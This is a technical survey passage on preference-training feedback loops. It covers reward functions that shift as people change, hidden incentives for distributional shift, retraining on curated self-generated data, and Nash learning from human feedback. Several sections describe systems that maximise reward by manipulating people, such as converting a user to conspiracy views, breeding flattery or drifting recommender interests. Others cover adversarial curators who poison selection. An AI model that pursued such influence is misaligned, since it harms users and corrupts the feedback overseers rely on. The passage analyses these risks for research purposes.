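Suppose that a plain answer always scores 1, while a flattering answer's score is twice the share of the policy's answers that are flattering, because annotators come to expect flattery. The reference policy gives each kind of answer half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. If 10 per cent of answers are flattering at the start, flattery scores 0.2, so myopic training almost eliminates it and the average score settles near 1. Foresighted training makes nearly every answer flattering, which brings the average score to nearly 2. If the flattery were instead an unfamiliar but better style of writing, the numbers would be the same, but most people would approve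 of the shift towards it.

The gradient derived by Gauthier and colleagues treats the true scores as fixed, so it omits the policy's influence on annotators. Lookahead FPO can still reward that influence, because it uses only the change in a response's score, whatever the cause. If annotators have come to like flattery, flattering responses score higher from one refit to the next, and the method adds a bonus just as it would if the reward model had been underrating those responses.

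Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by modelling a person who has a different reward function in each state of mind and an AI system whose actions can change that state. In one example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user named Bob. He initially dislikes it, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure earns 100. If the system maximises total reward, with each step scored by Bob's reward function at that step, its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him.

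Carroll and colleagues consider deterministic cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy brings about the change once the planning horizon is long enough.

A longer horizon can also remove an incentive for harmful influence. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it earns a high immediate reward. Planning further ahead removes this incentive because clickbait makes users trust later recommendations less, which eventually lowers their ratings. In Bob's case, the harm never lowers his ratings, because the change that harms him also makes him rate the content highly.

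Retraining the reward model may not reveal the problem either. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will truthfully report that he wants more conspiracy content. New labels correct a reward model's errors about what annotators prefer, but they cannot restore a preference the annotators no longer hold. Preferences cannot change in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues, because a frozen model or a fixed formula supplies the labels. The evidence from these experiments about refitting and foresight therefore applies to people only to the extent that the policy leaves people's standards unchanged.

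One could instead judge everything by the person's original preferences. This removes the reward for making a person easier to please, but the system then can't respond when someone changes their mind for good reasons. It can also still influence the person. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him unhappy. A system that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into it and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

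Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious requires the system's behaviour to score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF for language models closest to two of the other objectives. One judges the whole interaction by the person's final preferences, which rewards influence even more than using ratings collected along the way does. The other counts only the next step.

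### Myopic training can still find the incentive

Foresight can give a policy a reason to influence its judges, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that keeping training myopic is not always a sufficient safeguard. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if acting on it would improve the learner's performance but the training method does not lead the learner to do so. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

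In one test, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1. A myopic learner should always defect, and learners trained with a simple policy-gradient method did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher rewards in later rounds, so the selection step copied them.

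Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed the test in three of five runs without any selection over longer periods, even when set to ignore future rewards. When an agent that rarely changes its behaviour cooperates, it has usually cooperated in the previous round too. It therefore tends to receive the benefit of the earlier cooperation as it cooperates again, and it overestimates the immediate value of cooperating.

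They also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them and used the service less if they disliked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable before it can benefit from changing users' interests.

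Developers of language models also select among training runs and checkpoints. If they keep the version that returning users rate highest, they may select for influence on those users, even though no individual training step optimizes for future ratings.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one copy went to the next learner to use it. For preference training, the equivalent would be to rotate annotators among separately trained policies. Moving the learners did not work in the news simulation. In the simple tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when populations were small and selection was frequent.

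## Retraining on selected samples of the policy's own output

Selection can also act on single responses instead of whole training runs. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the user enlarges the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images. A model trained on it learns from people's choices, though it never receives a score or a rejected image. If an earlier version of the same model generated the images, the process forms a loop. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeating this loop maximises the users' reward, although no step computes that reward.

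### From picks to the next policy

As before, $r(y)$ is the reward of a response, and $w(y) = e^{r(y)}$ is its strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy draws a pool of $K$ independent responses.
2. A selector picks one of them, with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the pool.
3. Developers train the next policy to make the picks as likely as possible.

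With unlimited picks and a network that can represent any distribution, the next policy is simply the distribution of the picks. A given position in the pool holds $y$ with probability $\pi_t(y)$, and $y$ must then win against the other $K-1$ draws. All $K$ positions contribute equally, so

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}\sim\pi_t}\left[\frac{K\,w(y)}{w(y) + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} w(y_i)}\right].$$

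The multiplier $H_t(y)$ is $K$ times the chance that $y$ wins its pool. If all responses are equally strong, the multiplier equals 1 and retraining changes nothing. It cannot exceed $K$, and a response with probability zero stays at zero.

Suppose that responses are either good or bad, and that the selector favours a good one over a bad one 3 to 1. Let $p$ be the share of good responses and let $K=2$. The pick is good if both candidates are good, which has probability $p^2$, and three times in four if only one is, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. Adding these up gives

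$$p_{t+1} = p_t^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2p_t(1-p_t) = p_t\,(1.5 - 0.5\,p_t).$$

From 0.20, the share of good responses rises to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.50, reaches 0.99 after ten rounds, and continues towards 1.

Larger pools make selection stronger. As $K$ grows, the average strength in the pool settles at the policy's mean strength, and the multiplier approaches

$$H_t(y) \to \frac{w(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]} .$$

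If the share of good responses starts at 0.20, one round of retraining raises it to 0.28 with $K=2$, 0.34 with $K=4$, 0.39 with $K=8$ and 0.43 as $K \to \infty$.

In that limit, each round multiplies every probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and normalises. This is the KL-regularised step with $\beta = 1$ and the previous policy as the reference, so the loop is a case of the runaway with a constant reward described in the first section. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds of selecting preferred samples have the same effect as one KL-regularised optimisation from $\pi_0$ with $\beta = 1/t$. Stopping after a few rounds therefore implicitly penalises KL divergence from $\pi_0$.

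### Why the reward rises and where it stops

The increase in reward depends on how much the responses differ. For two candidates with strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, the expected strength of the pick is

$$\frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2}{w_1+w_2} = \frac{w_1+w_2}{2} + \frac{(w_1-w_2)^2}{2(w_1+w_2)} .$$

The first term is what a random choice would give, and the second is the gain from selection. Averaged over draws, $(w_1-w_2)^2$ is twice the variance of the strength, and $w_1+w_2$ is at most twice the largest strength $w_{\max}$. The gain is therefore at least the variance divided by $2w_{\max}$. For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues obtain

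$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}[w]}{w_{\max}} .$$

In the example, good responses have strength 3 and bad ones have strength 1. The mean strength starts at 1.40 with a variance of 0.64, so the bound implies a mean of at least 1.51 after one round. The actual mean is 1.56.

The mean strength cannot rise above $w_{\max}$, so the gains must shrink to zero, and so must the variance. The fixed points are exactly the policies whose responses all have the same reward. Under such a policy, every candidate is equally likely to win, so the next round leaves the policy unchanged. A policy that gives positive probability to responses with different rewards has positive variance, so the next round changes it.

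Most of these fixed points are unstable. In the example, a policy that gives only bad responses is a fixed point, but if it gives even a few good ones, their share grows by nearly half each round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the initial policy gives the best responses some probability, the loop converges to the initial policy restricted to those responses. If there is a single best response, the policy converges to giving only that one. If there are several, they keep their relative probabilities because the multiplier depends only on the reward. For example, if one of two equally good responses is initially three times as common as the other, it stays three times as common.

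Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated selector kept 2,500. With a reward proportional to a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. Nothing in this reward mentioned a particular class, yet the class shares became more and more unequal, because classifiers recognise some classes more confidently than others. (Selection by a model's own confidence raises further problems.)

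### Adding reference data

One way to prevent collapse is to mix the picks with data from a fixed reference policy. If $\alpha$ is the mixing weight, the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_t(y)\,H_t(y) .$$

Mixing in data from a reference policy preserves diversity but removes most of the improvement. In the example, suppose 60 per cent of the training data comes from a reference policy whose responses are good 20 per cent of the time. Then $p_{t+1} = 0.12 + 0.6\,p_t - 0.2\,p_t^2$, and the share of good responses rises from 0.20 to 0.23, 0.25 and 0.26 over three rounds, then settles near 0.265.

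Ferbach and colleagues proved that such a loop keeps a higher expected strength than the reference policy and, with enough reference data, stays within a fixed KL divergence of it. They left open whether the loop converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) answer this for part of the range in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. The table gives their results for a finite set of responses, where the starting and reference policies both give every response a nonzero probability.

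| Reference data | Pool | Convergence | Limit | Effect of small reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | finite | proven | best responses, in their initial proportions | can replace the limit entirely |
| none | infinite | proven | same | can replace the limit entirely |
| share $\alpha$ | finite | proven for $\alpha > 1 - 1/K$ | unique, no general formula | bounded, for $\alpha > 1 - 1/K$ |
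| share $\alpha$ | infinite | proven for any $\alpha > 0$ | unique, explicit formula | small |

The threshold for finite pools comes from a contraction argument. If two policies differ by $\delta$ in total variation, their draws can be coupled so that they differ with probability $\delta$. Two pools of $K$ such draws then match with probability at least $1-K\delta$, and matching pools give the same pick, so the distributions of the picks differ by at most $K\delta$. Mixing in reference data reduces this bound to $K(1-\alpha)\delta$, so the loop contracts when $K(1-\alpha) < 1$.

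This guarantee requires more than 50 per cent reference data for $K=2$, more than 75 per cent for $K=4$ and more than 87.5 per cent for $K=8$. A service that shows four images at a time would need to take more than three quarters of its training data from outside the loop.

The loop may converge with far less reference data than the threshold requires. With 10 per cent reference data and $K=2$, the example becomes $p_{t+1} = 0.02 + 1.35\,p_t - 0.45\,p_t^2$, and $p_t$ converges to about 0.83 from every starting value, although $K(1-\alpha)$ is 1.8. Zhao and colleagues leave the general case below the threshold open. The threshold rises towards 100 per cent as the pool grows, yet for an infinite pool any positive share of reference data is enough. This suggests that the threshold reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of the loop.

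For an infinite pool, they can also write down the limit:

$$\pi_*(y) = \frac{\alpha\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,w(y)/c},$$

where $c$ is the mean strength under $\pi_*$ itself. With 60 per cent reference data, the limit in the example is 0.38, compared with 0.265 for $K=2$.

### How errors in the reward affect the limit

Without reference data, the limit depends only on which responses have the highest reward, however small their advantage. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B half the time each, and A's reward is higher by 0.01. The loop converges to A, but if an error lowers A's reward by 0.01 and raises B's by the same amount, it converges to B. Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever some responses have rewards close enough to the highest for the error to reverse their order.

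The theorem describes the limit, which the loop approaches slowly when rewards are nearly equal. Even with an infinite pool, ten rounds would raise the share of A only from 50 to 52.5 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take about 460 rounds. An error this small therefore has little effect over a few rounds.

With enough reference data, the limit cannot jump. If no reward changes by more than $d$ and $\rho = K(1-\alpha)$ is below 1, Zhao and colleagues show that the policy moves by at most

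$$\frac{d\,\rho}{4(1-\rho)}$$

in total variation, no matter how many rounds follow. With $K=2$ and 60 per cent reference data, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the bound equals $d$. Raising the reward of good responses by 0.1 and lowering that of bad ones by 0.1 can thus move the share of good responses by at most 10 percentage points. In the example, it moves by about one point, from 0.265 to 0.276.

### When selectors disagree

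In practice, the people selecting responses do not all share one reward function. Zhao and colleagues represent these differences by adding random noise to each reward. The convergence results above still hold if the noise has the same distribution for every response. If people disagree more about some responses than others, which response wins can depend on the size of the pool.

Suppose that A always has a reward of 1, while B's reward varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1. In a direct comparison, A wins about 54 per cent of the time, so a loop with $K=2$ converges to A. In a very large pool, the outcome depends on the average of $e^r$. If B's reward is normally distributed, this average is about 3.7 for B and 2.7 for A, so the loop converges to B. This happens because a large pool contains many copies of B, and some of them receive exceptionally high rewards.

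That model draws the noise separately for each candidate, even within one pool. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider selectors with consistent but conflicting tastes. For each pick, one reward function applies with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. They call this *pluralistic* curation. For large pools the multiplier becomes

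$$H_t(y) = q\,\frac{w_1(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w_1]} + (1-q)\,\frac{w_2(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w_2]} .$$

Each reward is divided by its current average. If responses that the second group likes become rare, that group's average reward falls, so the few that remain get a larger boost. This can keep both kinds of response in the policy without any reference data.

For two responses, the limit has a simple form. Suppose that the first group favours A by $m$ to 1 and the second favours B by the same ratio, with $q$ at least one half. If $m$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$, the share of A converges from every mixed start to

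$$q + \frac{2q-1}{m-1} .$$

With $q=0.7$ and $m=9$, A ends with 75 per cent, slightly more than the first group's share of the picks. With $m=3$, A ends with 90 per cent, and with $m=2$, B disappears. Averaging the rewards instead of alternating between them would favour A whenever $q$ is above one half, and the loop would converge to A alone.

Falahati and colleagues prove a general version under two conditions. Each group must give clearly lower rewards to the other group's favourites, so that its picks seldom reinforce them. Every response outside the two sets of favourites must also have a multiplier below 1 by some fixed margin in every round. The second condition is hard to check in advance because the multiplier depends on how the policy changes from round to round. When both conditions hold and the groups are far enough apart relative to $q$, the policy keeps responses from both sets.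 Their shares approach $q$ and $1-q$ as the separation grows.

They interpret this limit as a *weighted Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement, with each gain raised to the power of that party's weight. Here, without an agreement, each group would get a policy that gives only the other group's favourites. If a fraction $a$ of the responses are the first group's favourites, the gains are proportional to $a$ and $1-a$, so the weighted product is proportional to $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $a=q$. The loop reaches this point only in an idealised case where rewards are constant within each set of favourites and neither group's picks reinforce the other's.

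The result falls short of a fair compromise because the bargaining problem allows only mixtures of the two sets. Suppose that $q$ is one half and that one group favours response A and the other favours B. Each group gives its favourite a strength of 9 and the other's a strength of 1, and both give a third response, C, a strength of 4. An even mixture of A and B gives each group an expected reward of 1.10, while C would give each group 1.39. The loop nevertheless eliminates C, which would take over only if its strength were above the mixture's mean strength of 5.

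On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the class shares, which is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common. The entropy was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences, and 1.69 with five. With two preferences and $q = 0.3$, however, it was 0.04, so a single class made up more than 99 per cent of the images. The theory predicts that the minority would have kept about 30 per cent if the preferences had been well separated. Either they were not well separated, or errors in retraining removed a minority that the ideal update would have kept.

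The order of selection also matters. An earlier paper, *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), studies a model's owner and its users selecting one after the other in each round. If some responses are best for both, only those survive. If none are, the owner's favourites survive and the users' preferences decide only among them. This happens because the analysis sets the next policy equal to the owner's selection. If both selections fully shaped the next policy, their strengths would multiply when pools are large, and the loop would maximise the sum of the two rewards regardless of the order.

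Random alternation can preserve both sides' favourites, give the two sides equal influence and reach a limit independent of the start. For example, with $q=1/2$ and $m=9$, the two-response loop above converges to equal shares from every mixed start. The same paper's claim that no recursive Bradley–Terry selection can achieve all three is therefore too broad.

### Selectors who want the loop to fail

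Some selectors may be hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let $\phi$ be the attackers' share of the picks and $\tilde w$ the strengths they use. The update has the same form as pluralistic curation, with the attackers as the second group. For large pools, the honest users' mean strength changes in one round by

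$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}[w,\tilde w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\tilde w]} .$$

If the attackers' preferences correlate positively with those of honest users, both terms raise the reward. Careless or idiosyncratic selectors may slow progress without reversing it. A negative covariance can outweigh the first term and lower the reward.

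The damage also depends on the size of the pool. In the example with good and bad responses, suppose a fifth of the selectors pick a bad response whenever they can. In a very large pool they always can, so a fifth of all picks are bad and the share of good responses settles at 70 per cent. With $K=2$, these selectors often see two good responses and must pick a good one. The update is then $p_{t+1} = p_t(1.2 - 0.2\,p_t)$, which still converges to 1, but more slowly.

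In Wei and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, users preferred the classes in a fixed order, and an attacker could reverse 20 per cent of the recorded comparisons. When the reversals were random, the model still produced a reasonable share of images from the two most popular classes. When the attacker chose which comparisons to reverse, the model ended up producing mostly the least popular classes. A reward model learned from the comparisons selected the images, so reversing a fifth of the comparisons could change much more than a fifth of the selections.

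Mixing in real images as reference data gave only partial protection. It pulled the class shares back towards those of the real data but did not move the model towards what users preferred. Robustness as Zhao and colleagues define it has the same limit, because keeping a policy close to its reference reduces the influence of good selectors as well as bad ones.

### When the selectors' tastes follow the policy

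So far, each selector's preferences have stayed fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let them drift towards what the policy produces in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They represent each response as a list of features and the users' preferences as a direction in the same space. After every round, this direction moves part of the way towards the average features of the new policy's output.

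Without reference data, any response can become the permanent outcome. Wei and colleagues prove that a response takes over, and users come to prefer it, if no other response shares its features and it starts out common enough and close enough to the users' taste. With a fixed reward, the best response wins even if it was rare at first, but when tastes drift, an inferior response can win because of its head start. New ratings would not reveal this, as in Bob's case.

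With enough reference data, the process again converges to a single equilibrium from every starting policy. The proof bounds how much selection can amplify a difference between two policies by $2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau})$, where $\tau$ measures how sharply users discriminate. At $\tau = 1$, the largest possible ratio between two strengths is only about 7, but the bound is about 139, so a contraction argument that relies on it needs more than 99 per cent reference data. For pools of two with fixed tastes, Zhao and colleagues' argument gives a bound of 2 instead of 139, so the true requirement is probably much lower.

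## Preferences measured against the current policy

A preference signal can also change when nobody's tastes drift and nobody refits a model. Suppose that training rewards a response according to how often annotators would prefer it to a response from the current policy:

$$P(y \succ \pi) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

The preference function $P(y \succ y')$ is fixed, but every update to the policy changes the opponent and therefore the score of every response.

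In a sharper version of the three-annotator cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. Against a policy that almost always gives A, C wins 90 per cent of its comparisons, A wins 50 per cent and B wins 10 per cent. Once the policy has switched to C, B wins 90 per cent, C wins 50 per cent and A wins 10 per cent.

A Bradley–Terry reward refitted to the policy that favours A therefore ranks C first, A second and B last. Adjacent rewards differ by $\log 9$, so the fitted reward predicts that C beats B almost 99 per cent of the time, although annotators prefer B to C nine times in ten. Training then moves the policy to C. The next refit ranks B highest, and the one after that ranks A highest.

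Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts which one annotators would prefer. Such a model can represent the cycle, so it gets the comparison between B and C right, but the policy can still cycle. If the reward is the win rate against the current policy, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that starts at A gives C about 98 per cent of the time after one round, mostly B after the second and mostly A after the third, and it never converges.

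### The equilibrium of the preference game

The solution is to look for a policy that no other policy beats. Munos and colleagues call this approach *Nash learning from human feedback*. In the underlying game, two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the win rate of its policy against the other's. The payoffs add up to 1, and at a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

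An equilibrium exists whenever the number of responses is finite. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest win rate $v$ that one player can guarantee is also the lowest the other can hold it to. The payoffs add up to 1, so the highest win rate the other player can guarantee is $1 - v$. Both players have the same options, so these two rates are equal and $v$ is one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. In the 90 per cent cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time.

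Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than the policy that maximises a fitted reward. In their example, three groups of annotators each hold one strong preference, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32.3, 33.8 and 33.8 per cent of the population, the best policy under a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the first response, while the equilibrium policy gives the three responses 33.8, 33.8 and 32.3 per cent of the time. Changing the size of one group by two percentage points can make the reward-maximising policy switch entirely to the second response, but the equilibrium hardly changes.

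This advantage depends on the cycle. If one response beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium always gives that response, even if it wins only 51 per cent of the time. With two responses, a drop in one's win rate from 51 to 49 per cent therefore switches the equilibrium entirely to the other.

### Why a KL penalty leaves only one equilibrium

A preference game can have many equilibria. If annotators are indifferent between all responses, every policy is one. Munos and colleagues remove this ambiguity by charging both players for departing from the reference policy, so that the player who chooses $\pi$ against $\pi'$ receives

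$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At the equilibrium, the policy is the exact KL-regularised response to its own win rates:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

This policy is therefore a fixed point of the update map when the reward is the win rate. In the 90 per cent cycle with a uniform reference, it assigns probability 1/3 to each option for every $\beta$.

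To see why there is only one, let $F_\pi(y) = P(y \succ \pi) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which measures how much the policy would gain by giving $y$ slightly more probability. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with difference $x = \pi - \pi'$,

$$\sum_y x(y)\,\big(F_\pi(y) - F_{\pi'}(y)\big) = x^{\top} P x \;-\; \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') + \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

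The game term $x^{\top} P x$ is zero. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats A 10 per cent of the time. Each such pair of probabilities adds up to 1, so the preference matrix satisfies $P + P^{\top} = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, the matrix with 1 in every entry (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026). Therefore $x^{\top} P x = \tfrac12(\sum_y x(y))^2$, which is zero because both policies' probabilities add up to 1, making the entries of $x$ add up to zero.

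Only the penalty is left, so the sum is negative for any two different policies, a property called *strict monotonicity*. If both policies are equilibria, neither can gain by moving towards the other, so the sum is at least zero and the two policies must be the same.

With the penalty, the regularised equilibrium can lose to other policies. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The regularised equilibrium gives A 73 per cent of the time, and a policy that always gives A beats it in 52.7 per cent of comparisons.

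### How monotonicity replaces contraction

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $\kappa$ is at most 1 for this signal, and the loop must contract when $\beta$ is above one half. In the 90 per cent cycle, the equal-thirds policy is locally stable for $\beta$ above about 0.23. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is unstable, although it remains the only regularised equilibrium.

Monotonicity holds for every positive $\beta$. It implies that a small enough step in the direction of a full round's update brings the policy closer to equilibrium, though the full round itself may not. Near equal thirds, the win rates push the policy sideways around the equilibrium, while the penalty pulls it inwards. With a step of size $\eta$, the inward pull is proportional to $\eta\beta$. The sideways push increases the distance from equilibrium only in proportion to $\eta^2$, just as a short step along the tangent of a circle barely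 leaves the circle, so the pull outweighs this effect when $\eta$ is small.

*Mirror descent* takes such small steps:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

When $\eta = 1/\beta$, the current policy appears in the formula only as the opponent, and the update is the full KL-regularised step. In the cycle with $\beta = 0.1$, the full step has $\eta = 10$ and multiplies a small deviation from equal thirds by 2.3. Any $\eta$ below about 3.2 shrinks the deviation.

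Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent as well. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta},$$

and then favours responses that beat this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_t\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

They prove that each round satisfies

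$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2 .$$

The proof uses the fact that the regularised equilibrium scores at least one half against any opponent, including the mixture. To first order, then, favouring responses that beat the mixture cannot undo the progress made by the penalty. The term $2\eta_t^2$ bounds the higher-order terms.

With a constant step size, this bound stops falling at $2\eta/\beta$. With $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$ it keeps falling, and after $T$ rounds

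$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)} .$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves a faster rate for mirror descent on the same regularised game. If $\eta$ is at most $\beta/(\beta^2 + \tfrac12)$, each round multiplies the divergence by at most $1-\eta\beta/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the largest permitted step, the divergence falls a hundredfold within about 470 rounds. Both theorems assume exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response, so neither covers a neural network trained on samples.

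Munos and colleagues tested a neural version on summarising Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. They kept the exponent on the reference policy constant, whereas in the theorem it shrinks over time. With an exponent of 0.125, the trained policy beat one trained purely against itself in 59 per cent of comparisons. A policy trained only against the fixed starting model beat the self-trained policy in just 21 per cent. It also beat the starting model slightly less often than the self-trained policy did (94 per cent versus 98), although it was trained specifically to do so. This suggests that differences in optimisation account for some of the results, and they did not tune the methods separately.

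### Averages and last policies

Without a KL penalty, mirror descent spirals away from equal thirds at any constant step size. With $\eta = 1$, each round increases a small deviation by about 2.6 per cent. The average of the policies from all rounds can still converge to the equilibrium.

The reason is short. The win rate of any policy $\pi$ against a uniform mixture of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_R$ is the average of its win rates against the members, and each member wins exactly half its comparisons against itself. The amount by which $\pi$ beats the mixture is therefore

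$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\big[P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - P(\pi_t \succ \pi_t)\big],$$

which is at most the training run's regret divided by $R$. Mirror descent with suitably small steps has a regret of order $\sqrt{R}$, so the advantage of any challenger shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$.

A sequence of policies can have this *average-iterate* convergence even if every policy in it is bad. In the cycle from A to C to B, three consecutive policies average to equal thirds, which is the exact equilibrium, but each policy loses to its successor about 87 per cent of the time. Using the average also requires storing every past policy, as with the stable mixtures of Farina and Perdomo. Developers normally deploy the latest model, so they need *last-iterate* convergence, in which the current policy approaches the equilibrium. Nash-MD has this property, but only for the regularised game.

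A small change to mirror descent gives last-iterate convergence without a penalty. The *optimistic* version replaces the current win rate with $2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})$, extrapolating the latest change one round ahead. In the 90 per cent cycle with $\eta = 1$, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one that shrinks by about 3 per cent per round. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the optimistic version converges to the original equilibrium at a linear rate after an initial phase, if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

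### COMAL and the equilibrium without a penalty

Liu and colleagues reach the unpenalised equilibrium by solving a sequence of penalised games. Their algorithm, COMAL, finds the regularised equilibrium with the current policy as the reference, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. One outer round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi_{t+1})/\beta\big).$$

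The opponent on the right is the new policy instead of the old one. That is why each round requires solving a game, usually by many steps of mirror descent, and it is also why the method converges. Taking logarithms and averaging over the unpenalised equilibrium $\pi^*$ and then over $\pi_{t+1}$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(P(\pi^* \succ \pi_{t+1}) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

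Neither term on the right can be negative, since $\pi^*$ wins at least half its comparisons against any policy. Every outer round therefore brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ or leaves it where it is, for any positive $\beta$.

The table compares the methods near equal thirds in the 90 per cent cycle with a uniform initial reference. A factor below 1 means the deviation from equal thirds shrinks.

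| Update | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL-regularised step | 0.1 | 10 | 2.31 |
| Mirror descent | 0.1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Nash-MD | 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Mirror descent, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Optimistic mirror descent, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| COMAL, one outer round | 0.1 | many inner steps | 0.40 |

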